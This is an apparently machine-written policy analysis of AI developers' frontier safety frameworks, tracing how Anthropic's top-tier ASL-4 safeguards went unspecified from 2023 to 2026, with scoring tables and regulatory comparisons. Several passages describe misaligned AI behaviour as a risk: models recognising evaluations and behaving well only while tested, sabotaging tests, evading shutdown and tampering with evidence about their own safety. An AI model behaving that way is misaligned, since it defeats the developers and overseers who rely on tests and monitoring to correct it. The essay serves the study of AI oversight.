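# Unspecified safeguards at the top risk tiers of AI developers' safety frameworks, and whether they show missing technique

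## How developer safety frameworks link capabilities to safeguards

A frontier safety framework is a policy under which an AI developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and promises stronger protections once a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. These policies mainly address disasters. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage on the order of hundreds of billions of dollars.

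Developers usually grade the danger in tiers. They tend to describe the protections at some length for tiers that current models have reached. For the highest tiers, several developers have described the danger without specifying the protections, as Anthropic did with a tier it called ASL-4 and OpenAI with one it calls Critical. The meaning of such a gap depends on how the rest of the policy works.

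### If a model can do this, then the developer must do that

Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its policy as one of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must take further measures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes several thresholds in its comparison of developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A higher threshold was the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Both depend on what someone could do with the model, regardless of its size or cost. Developers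 test whether a model has reached a threshold, typically during training, before release and again afterwards.

The "then" is a set of safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the risk from the model. Most frameworks add a stop rule, a promise to halt training or deployment if a model reaches the tier before its safeguards are ready.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that, according to tests, could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer must then ensure that users cannot get this help from the model and that nobody can steal the model and use it without restrictions. If the developer cannot block the help, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it has a harder problem, because the model already exists on its computers. It should protect the model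 as well as it can and build no more like it until its security is strong enough to prevent theft.

METR argued for making the promise conditional partly on political grounds. Some people think AI could be catastrophic and want a moratorium, while others think it is too early to worry. Both camps can sign a rule that stops development only when tests find a dangerous ability, since each expects the test results to support its view. This arrangement depends on reliable tests, and METR admitted that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. METR also allowed that a developer might continue past its own limits if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other remedy, provided it told its employees, its board and state authorities plainly that its work was no longer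 safe.

Stop rules vary in strength. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic highlighted its promise to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, date the removal of that promise to February 2026. OpenAI still had a stop rule in 2026, under which it will slow or stop systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides which risks are unacceptable. A company can also pause without a written promise. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. It did this in November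 2026, nine months after dropping its promise.

### Where the design came from

The design dates from September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on such policies, and it credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September, and METR's general account followed a week later. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in its announcement for originating the approach, and compared its own levels with the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs.

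OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, including nine from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had made the Seoul commitment but had not published a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents from the largest developers.

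Not all twelve frameworks contain the full if-then design. By METR's count, all describe safeguards for deployment and eleven cover the security of the model itself, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. At the end of 2025, Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI had stated no conditions for halting development.

Even where the parts are present, they can lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%, triple the median. According to the paper, vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell whether its planned response was adequate. If much of a framework is vague, a gap at the top tiers is less surprising than it would be in an otherwise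 precise document.

### Securing the model, blocking misuse, checking its aims

Frameworks guard against two broad dangers. Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for dangerous ends. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, and the fear is that a capable enough model with such aims could escape human control. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. He writes that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

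Security comes before either, because a model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. One security measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights, so that a thief who gets in cannot quickly copy out so large a file. Microsoft expects to need limits of this kind for its top tier. The security needed depends on the attacker, and the research organisation RAND grades it from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states.

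Barriers to misuse are meant to keep users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities. The standard example is Anthropic's classifiers, filters that check what users send to the model and what it sends back, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Companies can test such barriers by attacking them, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its filters. But these barriers work only while only the developer has the weights, since a thief could run the model without the filters.

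Addressing misalignment requires evidence about the model itself. Before OpenAI let more of its own staff use Astra, its most advanced model line in 2026, the model had to pass a set of tests for misaligned behaviour. Such tests are hard to rely on. A developer can test a filter by hiring attackers to try to get past it, but in a misalignment test the model itself may be the adversary, and if it can recognise the test, it may behave well only while the test lasts.

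### Promises about models that do not exist

A framework is useful only if developers write it before the danger arrives, which also makes it hard to write. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023. By early 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and take long sequences of actions on their own, and each new ability had brought new risks. Anyone who listed every safeguard in 2023 for a model three generations ahead would have been guessing what the model was, what it had access to and who was attacking it. Anthropic says this is why it defined its early levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones "largely undefined", hoping to fill them in as the abilities became clearer. This also limits the comparison with biosafety levels. Anthropic noted in 2023 that the biosafety system was relatively stable, whereas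 its own would almost certainly need rapid revision.

It has proved nearly as hard to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold as to specify the safeguards that should follow. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly. It could then no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to resolve the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial was finished. Unable to say whether its models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

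Developers also cannot easily predict when a safeguard will be ready. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Its deadline was January 2027, and it claimed only moderate confidence because this was a research problem and "progress may be hard to predict". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is only one goal, and a fairly concrete one, but in this case a company had a technique by autumn that it could not promise in February.

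METR expected some tiers to be very different. Its 2023 account gave the example of an AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly lead to such a system. METR wrote that the necessary protections were "very far from what can be achieved today" and might need major advances in basic science, which could take a long and unpredictable time. It suggested that a framework might commit the developer to an indefinite pause in such a case. From the start, then, Anthropic thought it was too early to say what the top-tier safeguards should be, while METR thought that adequate safeguards for some capabilities did not exist. These views are compatible, and either could explain why a policy leaves safeguards unspecified, so the omission alone does not show which one applies.

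### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A developer can make a promise about an unknown model by requiring a convincing safety case instead of listing measures. A safety argument, or safety case, is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company prepares a safety case and releases the model only after an internal governing body finds the case adequate. The safeguards can then change from one model to the next while the requirement stays the same.

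Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such an argument. It makes eight numbered claims about the risk that the company's models are misaligned. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that appears in all kinds of situations and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained these models, and direct tests of them. It grades each kind of evidence separately and gives none a grade stronger than "unlikely".

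Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, so the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is legitimate if the reasons do not share a weakness. They may share one, because Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both the direct tests of the new models and the reassuring record of the old ones are weaker evidence.

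OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but for now OpenAI treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

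Requiring a company to make the case that a model is safe therefore doesn't show that anyone can do so. The company must still say what would make the argument adequate, and for the most dangerous models it may not know that any better than it knows which safeguards to list. It may also have a fair idea but prefer not to commit itself. When a framework names a level of danger without specifying safeguards, it is therefore unclear whether nobody knows how to make such a model safe or the company has some other reason for the omission.

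## What counts as an unspecified safeguard

Developers can leave different parts of a risk tier unspecified. One that requires a convincing safety case but lists no safeguards has promised more than one that only names a dangerous capability. Dividing a tier into four parts and checking how much of each the developer has written down helps show these differences.

### The four parts of a tier

The trigger is the capability that puts a model in the tier. The goal is the harm the developer commits to preventing, including who or what might cause it, such as the model itself. The measures are what the developer will do. The test is the evidence that would show the measures are enough.

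Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had examples of all four for ASL-3, though not all for the same danger. One trigger was a model passing at least half of a set of tasks, such as writing a program that spreads itself across poorly protected computers. The security goal was that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not steal them without significant expense. The measures against misuse included classifiers to detect attempts. To pass the test, the safeguards had to keep world-class experts from getting help that would significantly enable a catastrophe, even after the experts had spent many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic.

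SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly pairs triggers with goals. When an indicator of risk crosses one threshold, an indicator of control must cross another. Its 65 criteria are too many for a tier that a developer describes in two sentences, so fewer, broader criteria are enough here.

| | Trigger | Goal | Measures | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which capability puts a model in the tier? | Which harm, caused by whom, must the developer prevent? | What will the developer do? | What evidence would show that the measures are enough? |
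| Absent | A name for the tier and nothing more | No harm and no attacker | None | None, or only the name of whoever decides |
| Outline | A description that experts could apply differently to the same model | A harm or an attacker, but not both | Examples, options or research plans | A kind of evidence, with no standard for passing |
| Complete | A description that lets outsiders with the results agree | The harm, the attacker and how far protection must go | Steps that an auditor could check | The evidence and the result that counts as a pass |

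A tier is blank, and its safeguards unspecified, when the developer has at least outlined the trigger but has not fully specified either the measures it will take or the test they must pass. Either one would let outsiders see what the developer regards as enough. With a complete list of measures, they can check whether the developer has carried them all out and argue about whether they are sufficient. If the test is complete, they can accept any measures that pass it. A goal such as "No terrorist will get help from this model" is not enough, because outsiders can't work out from it how the developer will achieve it or how anyone would know whether it had succeeded.

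The sheet records what a developer has written down but doesn't assess its quality. SaferAI acknowledges that its own scores have the same limit, since a company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

A stop rule goes beside the four columns, since it makes a blank less dangerous but does not fill it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model came close to the next level, training would not resume until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

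### An invented example

Suppose a developer publishes this top tier, for a model that could attack power grids.

| | Trigger | Goal | Measures | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Working alone, the model takes over a replica of a grid's control system in at least two of ten attempts. | We will prevent serious attacks on electricity supplies. | We may limit access to vetted customers and monitor use. We will develop further safeguards. | The chief executive will confirm that the remaining risk is acceptable. |
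| Score | Complete | Outline | Outline | Absent |

The developer adds that it will not release such a model until its safeguards are ready.

This tier is blank, although its trigger is clear enough, since anyone who watched the ten attempts could count the successes. The goal includes a harm but no attacker, and safeguards that stop a lone criminal might do nothing against an army's hackers. The measures use the word "may", so the developer isn't committed to any of them, and "further safeguards" could be anything. The test specifies who will decide but not what evidence would persuade that person.

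The missing test also weakens the stop rule. The developer has promised not to release the model until the safeguards are ready, but it has not said what would make them ready, so only the developer can tell when they are. The promise also leaves the developer free to keep training the model and using it internally.

Now suppose the developer rewrites only the test, so that five outside teams, each with a vetted customer's access and 200 hours, must all fail to take over the replica. The tier is no longer unspecified, although its measures are no more detailed than before. The developer may still not know how to build safeguards that would pass. But outsiders now know what it has promised to achieve, and they can point out if it releases the model without passing.

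### Gaps that look like blanks

Developers sometimes leave a safeguard out of a framework because they prefer not to describe it, and they have good reason to keep security details private, since those would help a thief. In 2023 Anthropic published only a summary of its security commitments and promised a fuller list later, so those commitments should not be recorded as absent. If a developer says nothing, though, outsiders cannot distinguish a secret safeguard from one that does not exist, and SaferAI thinks they would need independent audits to do so. It is then fair to record the safeguard as absent, with the caution that this describes the document and may not describe the company.

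A developer may also specify safeguards before putting them in place. In 2023, Anthropic listed its ASL-3 measures and noted that it was still preparing them. Outsiders can track a company's progress against such a list. The technique may still be missing, because a company can promise a filter that nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

A vague trigger leaves it unclear when a developer should apply its safeguards, whereas an unspecified safeguard leaves it unclear what the developer should do, even if everyone agrees that a model has reached the tier. SaferAI found that most developers used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to a weapon-maker is meaningful, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for measurable thresholds. A developer with a vague trigger could put off its safeguards indefinitely by judging each new model to be just short of the threshold.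 It could also apply them as a precaution, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards.

### Biosafety level 4

Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the biosafety levels, so they are a natural test of the definition. Biosafety level 4, the strictest of the four, is for viruses such as Ebola. Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply, or handle the virus through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets. *Summary of Changes* (2021), a guide by the biosafety association ABSA International to the 2020 edition of the US government's laboratory manual, lists separate criteria for each level (those for level 4 start on page 51), so none of the levels has unspecified safeguards.

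Safeguards are easier to specify for a virus than for a future AI system. As Anthropic pointed out in 2023, the highest biosafety levels cover dangerous pathogens that exist today, while its own higher levels were for systems that nobody had built. Biologists can study how a virus spreads and choose barriers accordingly. The resulting list can also stay in use for years. The biosafety manual's fifth and sixth editions were published eleven years apart. Anthropic intended "ASL-4" to refer mainly to a set of safety measures, as "BSL-4" does, but it had not yet written the ASL-4 measures.

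Even the biosafety manual leaves laboratories some choice of method. Potts, a US government biosafety official, describes it in the presentation *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* as "performance-based guidelines", which set a result for the laboratory to achieve.

The comparison fits some AI safeguards better than others. Many security measures work in much the same way whatever they protect, so developers can borrow them from companies that have never trained a model. Filters against misuse have no such precedent. The best security provisions SaferAI found scored 74%, compared with 40% for the best safeguards against misuse, and SaferAI suggests the same explanation for the gap. A developer therefore has less excuse for not specifying its security measures, at least those against ordinary criminals, than for not specifying safeguards that depend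 on what the model can do.

### Rules that leave the measures open

Some regulators omit measures on purpose. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use a cliff as an example. A prescriptive rule would require a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule would require the owner to keep people from falling over, by a rail or any other means that works. Penny and Eaton, who worked for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, and their co-authors thought goals had clear advantages. A list of required measures reflects best practice at the time it was written, and in a fast-changing industry it can end up preventing better practice. And if an operator does everything on the list and an accident happens anyway, the fault appears to lie with whoever wrote the list.

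Britain moved towards goal-setting safety regulation for offshore oil after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 men. Hansard (1990) records the government's response to Lord Cullen's public inquiry. Each operator would prepare a safety case covering its management, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. New regulations would mainly set goals, though the energy secretary, John Wakeham, expected to keep some detailed prescriptions. No new installation should start operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case, but existing ones had only to submit theirs as urgently as practicable. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's complaint that many of the old regulations imposed solutions and so discouraged sound innovations.

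The later *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) show how little such a rule has to specify. The operator must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has taken or will take "suitable measures" to control the risks. The rule on what a safety case must demonstrate does not prescribe those measures, and the operator can leave out details that nobody could reasonably expect it to include when it submits the case.

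The measures column is therefore nearly empty. The test may also be incomplete, because "suitable" could mean almost anything. On that wording alone the tier would be blank, but it isn't, because a regulator outside the company can refuse the case. Cullen also made recommendations on the acceptance criteria and on what a case should show, for example that the operator had minimised its workers' exposure to accidents.

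According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the same would hold for AI. If the law required companies only to keep risks acceptable, regulators would have to judge how far each framework achieved that. Under their own frameworks, developers mostly judge themselves, and SaferAI found that their executives typically make the final decision.

For the most part, the offshore industry did not lack technique. Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had based his recommendations on existing best practice, and the inquiry had traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management. But *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations* (1996), published by the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, covers ten of his 106 recommendations that did need research. A goal-based regime can thus include problems that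 the industry already knows how to solve and a few that it does not. The lack of prescribed measures would not have shown which problems still needed research.

### Why a missing test is more telling

Regulators can leave the measures open because they still set a test that the measures must pass. The owner of the cliff may fence it in any way, provided the owner can show that people will not fall. Without that condition, a fence that stopped no one would be allowed. A wish for flexibility therefore explains a missing list of measures much better than it explains a missing test.

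Writing a test also takes knowledge, which even experienced regulators sometimes lack. Penny and colleagues describe a draft rule for air traffic control software that set five levels of rigour for the evidence. The higher levels required a second, independent argument, partly because a single kind of evidence can only show so much. Testing, for example, cannot convincingly show that software will run for much more than 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, between failures. They also thought that regulators should ask for stronger evidence when a project was complex or novel, or involved many subcontractors. They tried scoring methods and decision graphs but found no procedure suitable for a regulation, so they left this part out of the draft.

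That is one example, and a company may omit a test simply to avoid binding itself. Developers also rarely set clear tests for any tier. None of the twelve developers assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* proved that its measures against theft or misuse met their stated goals. None scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a limit on how often attackers get past them. If a developer sets no clear test for any tier, the lack of one at the top reveals little about that tier.

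Comparisons can help show whether an unspecified safeguard reflects missing technique. SaferAI distinguishes adoption problems, where companies have not taken up existing good practice, from innovation problems, where good practice may not exist yet. It suspects that weak governance is an adoption problem, because banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees, while weak risk analysis may be an innovation problem. If one developer has written a usable test for a tier, its rivals' lack of one at a similar tier looks more like an adoption problem. Within a single framework, if a developer has set a passing mark for a lower tier, as Anthropic did for ASL-3 in 2023, but none for the tier above, a general habit of vagueness cannot explain the difference.

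## Anthropic's ASL-4, from 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It sketched the ASL-4 safeguards in the first version, postponed describing them in 2025, and in February 2026 stopped using ASL-4 as a name for future safeguards.

### The 2023 sketch

Near the end of version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that it was too early to define ASL-4 with any confidence. It guessed that a model would qualify if it met at least one of three descriptions. The model might be the main source of national security risk in some field, so that experts discussing cybersecurity, for example, would mostly mean attacks involving AI. It might be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, though people could still stop it with a focused effort. Or its weights might be a "massive boost" to a malicious group building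 its own AI. These descriptions only outlined a trigger, because experts could disagree about whether a given model fitted them.

Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know the right safeguards, but thought that guessing at them would let it start preparing. It guessed that stealing the model should be prohibitively costly even for a state helped by the model itself and a significant number of Anthropic's employees. That might require secure rooms like those where intelligence agencies handle secret documents. Safety research would have to advance far enough for Anthropic to make an "affirmative case", an argument that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe of their own accord. Its evaluations would have to measure what many cooperating models could do, and account for the possibility that a model would try to sabotage the test. Automated systems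 would monitor all use of the model, including by staff, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown. Outside auditors would check these measures.

The measures were also an outline, because Anthropic gave them only as examples. The test was an outline too, because Anthropic named two kinds of evidence, an affirmative case and an audit, but set no standard that either had to meet. The goal was an outline for misuse but complete for theft, where Anthropic described the attacker, the help the attacker might have and how hard the theft should be.

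Anthropic gave two explanations for going no further. One was that any safeguards it fixed so early would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". The other was that it lacked the means. It expected ASL-4 security to need new research and several years of planning. It also thought the higher levels might need breakthroughs, for instance to produce positive evidence that a model was safe, which it called "generally not possible today". Anthropic was plainly admitting that it lacked some techniques, but this does not obviously extend to outside audits, which other industries have used for decades.

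### One promise in two versions

Early in the same document, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the next page, it promised only to define ASL-4 *evaluations* before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Its detailed ASL-3 commitments also include this narrower promise, and require it to define the dangerous capabilities and the tests for early signs of them.

Evaluations would show Anthropic when a model was nearing ASL-4, but not what safeguards to build in response. Defining ASL-4 should have meant describing those safeguards as well. In the same sentence as the broader promise, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, and its definitions of those levels included security and deployment measures. By Anthropic's own account, "ASL-4" also mainly meant a set of safeguards.

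The difference affected how much time Anthropic would have to prepare. If ASL-4 security needed several years of planning, a description of it published when the company reached ASL-3 would have given its engineers a head start. With only the tests, they could learn that dangerous capabilities were close and still not know what to build.

A separate rule was meant to keep Anthropic from scaling straight through the gap. The company planned to test a model every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken if methods had never improved. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute before a model became dangerous.

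When a model triggered a test, Anthropic would check whether the security for the next level was ready. If it was, the company would activate it and continue training. If not, training would stop while staff determined whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they could write a better test and resume. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level in the policy and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

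So if a model came close to ASL-4, Anthropic would have had to halt training until it had written the ASL-4 safeguards, which gave it a strong reason to write them if it wanted to keep scaling. But the rule was a weak constraint, because Anthropic would write the definition itself and had set no minimum for its contents. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

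### Thresholds without safeguards

Version 2.0, from October 2024, separated dangerous capabilities from safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "ASL" had until then also referred to models, but now meant only groups of safeguards. The capabilities became "capability thresholds", each requiring particular safeguards. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from every threshold. Version 2.0 also included a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research.

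In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split that research threshold in two and added one for weapons. The weapons threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear programmes of moderately resourced states. AI R&D-4 covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered those that could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI systems.

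Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, gave very different amounts of detail about the safeguards for these thresholds. For CBRN-4, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 standards for both security and deployment, but deferred describing them to "a future update". That entry included a trigger, a harm and an attacker but no measures or test, which is less than the 2023 sketch offered. For AI R&D-5, the policy called for at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing the weights, and Anthropic expected to need an affirmative case as well.

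The AI R&D-4 threshold came closest to having usable safeguards. Despite its number, it called only for ASL-3 security, but a model that crossed it also needed an affirmative case about the risks of misalignment. Anthropic had not said how strong that case must be. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage instead of relying on that judgement alone.

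Version 2.2 also moved one danger from a specified tier to an unspecified one by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 weapons risks came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one added little risk. That may be right for ASL-3, but the 2023 sketch had counted on ASL-4 security to withstand attackers with help from employees, and in 2025 nobody outside the company could tell what ASL-4 security would involve.

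### The dispute over whether ASL-4 was defined

In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the evaluations for the next level in advance. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

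Critics objected that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. Anthropic cited the thresholds it had published in March, but the critics' concern was that it had not published the safeguards.

Anthropic could defend itself fairly well against the charge that it broke the narrower promise. It had described the capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3, although it no longer fixed the tests for them in advance. It had also withdrawn the promise before it released Opus 4. Finally, it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model needed them, so a strict reader could say that the model had not reached ASL-3.

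The critics had the better argument about the broader promise. Since October 2024 Anthropic had used "ASL" to mean only safeguards, so publishing a threshold could not define ASL-4. The changelog for version 2.1 refers to the withdrawal of the promise about evaluations but not to the broader promise.

Anthropic's explanation also does not account for the missing safeguards. If thresholds do not fall into neat levels, it makes sense to stop promising a complete "next level", but that would not have prevented the company from describing the safeguards for CBRN-4, a single threshold with a single kind of attacker. The dispute does not show whether Anthropic was unable to describe them or chose not to.

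### The plan and the recommendation

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, had no ASL-4. Anthropic had concluded that one careful company could not keep the whole industry's risk low, so it separated what it would do alone from what every developer ought to do. In an appendix, it explained that it still used the term "ASL" for protections on existing models. For future capabilities, it had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

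In version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, four capabilities each have an entry in both columns.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends that every developer show with a "strong argument" |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
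| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | Even well-resourced groups will not become significantly more likely to cause one |
| Sabotage by models on which a company or government relies heavily | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and on the overall risk | The models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
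| Automating or dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Ambitious security projects, thorough monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments, attacks on its own filters, published Risk Reports | Neither users backed by leading states, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for new weapons, the successor to CBRN-4, or for automated research, the successor to AI R&D-5. For new weapons it gives only its plan. For automated research it expects to "lead the industry" in reducing risk, which it could do while falling well short of the recommendation.

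The triggers have become more precise. The one for new weapons applies if a model could give a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs the help that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could be as deadly as COVID-19 or worse. It covers only chemical and biological weapons, whereas CBRN-4 also covered radiological and nuclear ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached this threshold.

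Anthropic gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress could run at twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. This second condition is harder to meet than it may sound, because doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold.

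Anthropic rewrote this definition twice in five months. Version 3.0 was unclear about whether it meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The trigger still depends on what Anthropic "expects" and finds "plausible", so the definition remains an outline.

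Anthropic's goals are clearer than they were in 2023, but most are now listed as recommendations. For new weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security close to SL4, the fourth of RAND's five levels, and filters that even a well-funded group could not reliably get past. For automated research, it wants protection against insiders, including the chief executive. It also warns that AI systems may by that stage produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so developers should consider whether a model has tampered with it. These recommendations go well beyond the ASL-3 protections in Anthropic's own plan for new weapons. The company has a fair idea of the protection that models with these capabilities would need, but it has not promised to provide it.

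### What counts as a strong argument

Anthropic now relies on a "strong argument" in place of a test. It lists measures that the argument will "likely" need, but doesn't specify what result would make it strong enough. It acknowledges this difficulty, noting that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer that outside bodies, ideally with legal authority, decide which arguments are adequate.

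Until such bodies exist, Anthropic judges its own risk assessments. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too.

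In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one. He concluded that almost no meaningful commitments remained on releasing models. That is a little too strong, because Anthropic must still publish its reasoning and sometimes submit it to outsiders. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out important information, at least one independent reviewer must see nearly all of the report. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims. But a reviewer who finds the argument weak cannot stop Anthropic from going ahead, so Anthropic still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

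Anthropic's explanations for leaving the details of the safeguards open have hardly changed since 2023. It writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which safeguards will be needed, which suggests that it does not know. It also writes that the present wording "leaves flexibility", which would be a reason to omit the details even if it knew them.

Anthropic has replaced its general stop rule with commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their protections. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost,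 Anthropic will try to catch up but may not wait. None of these commitments clearly covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably where a delay would hurt Anthropic most. In that case, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

These are the scores for the successive entries.

| Entry | Trigger | Goal | Measures | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-4, 2023 | Outline | Complete for theft, otherwise outline | Outline | Outline |
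| CBRN-4, 2025 | Outline | Outline | Absent | Absent |
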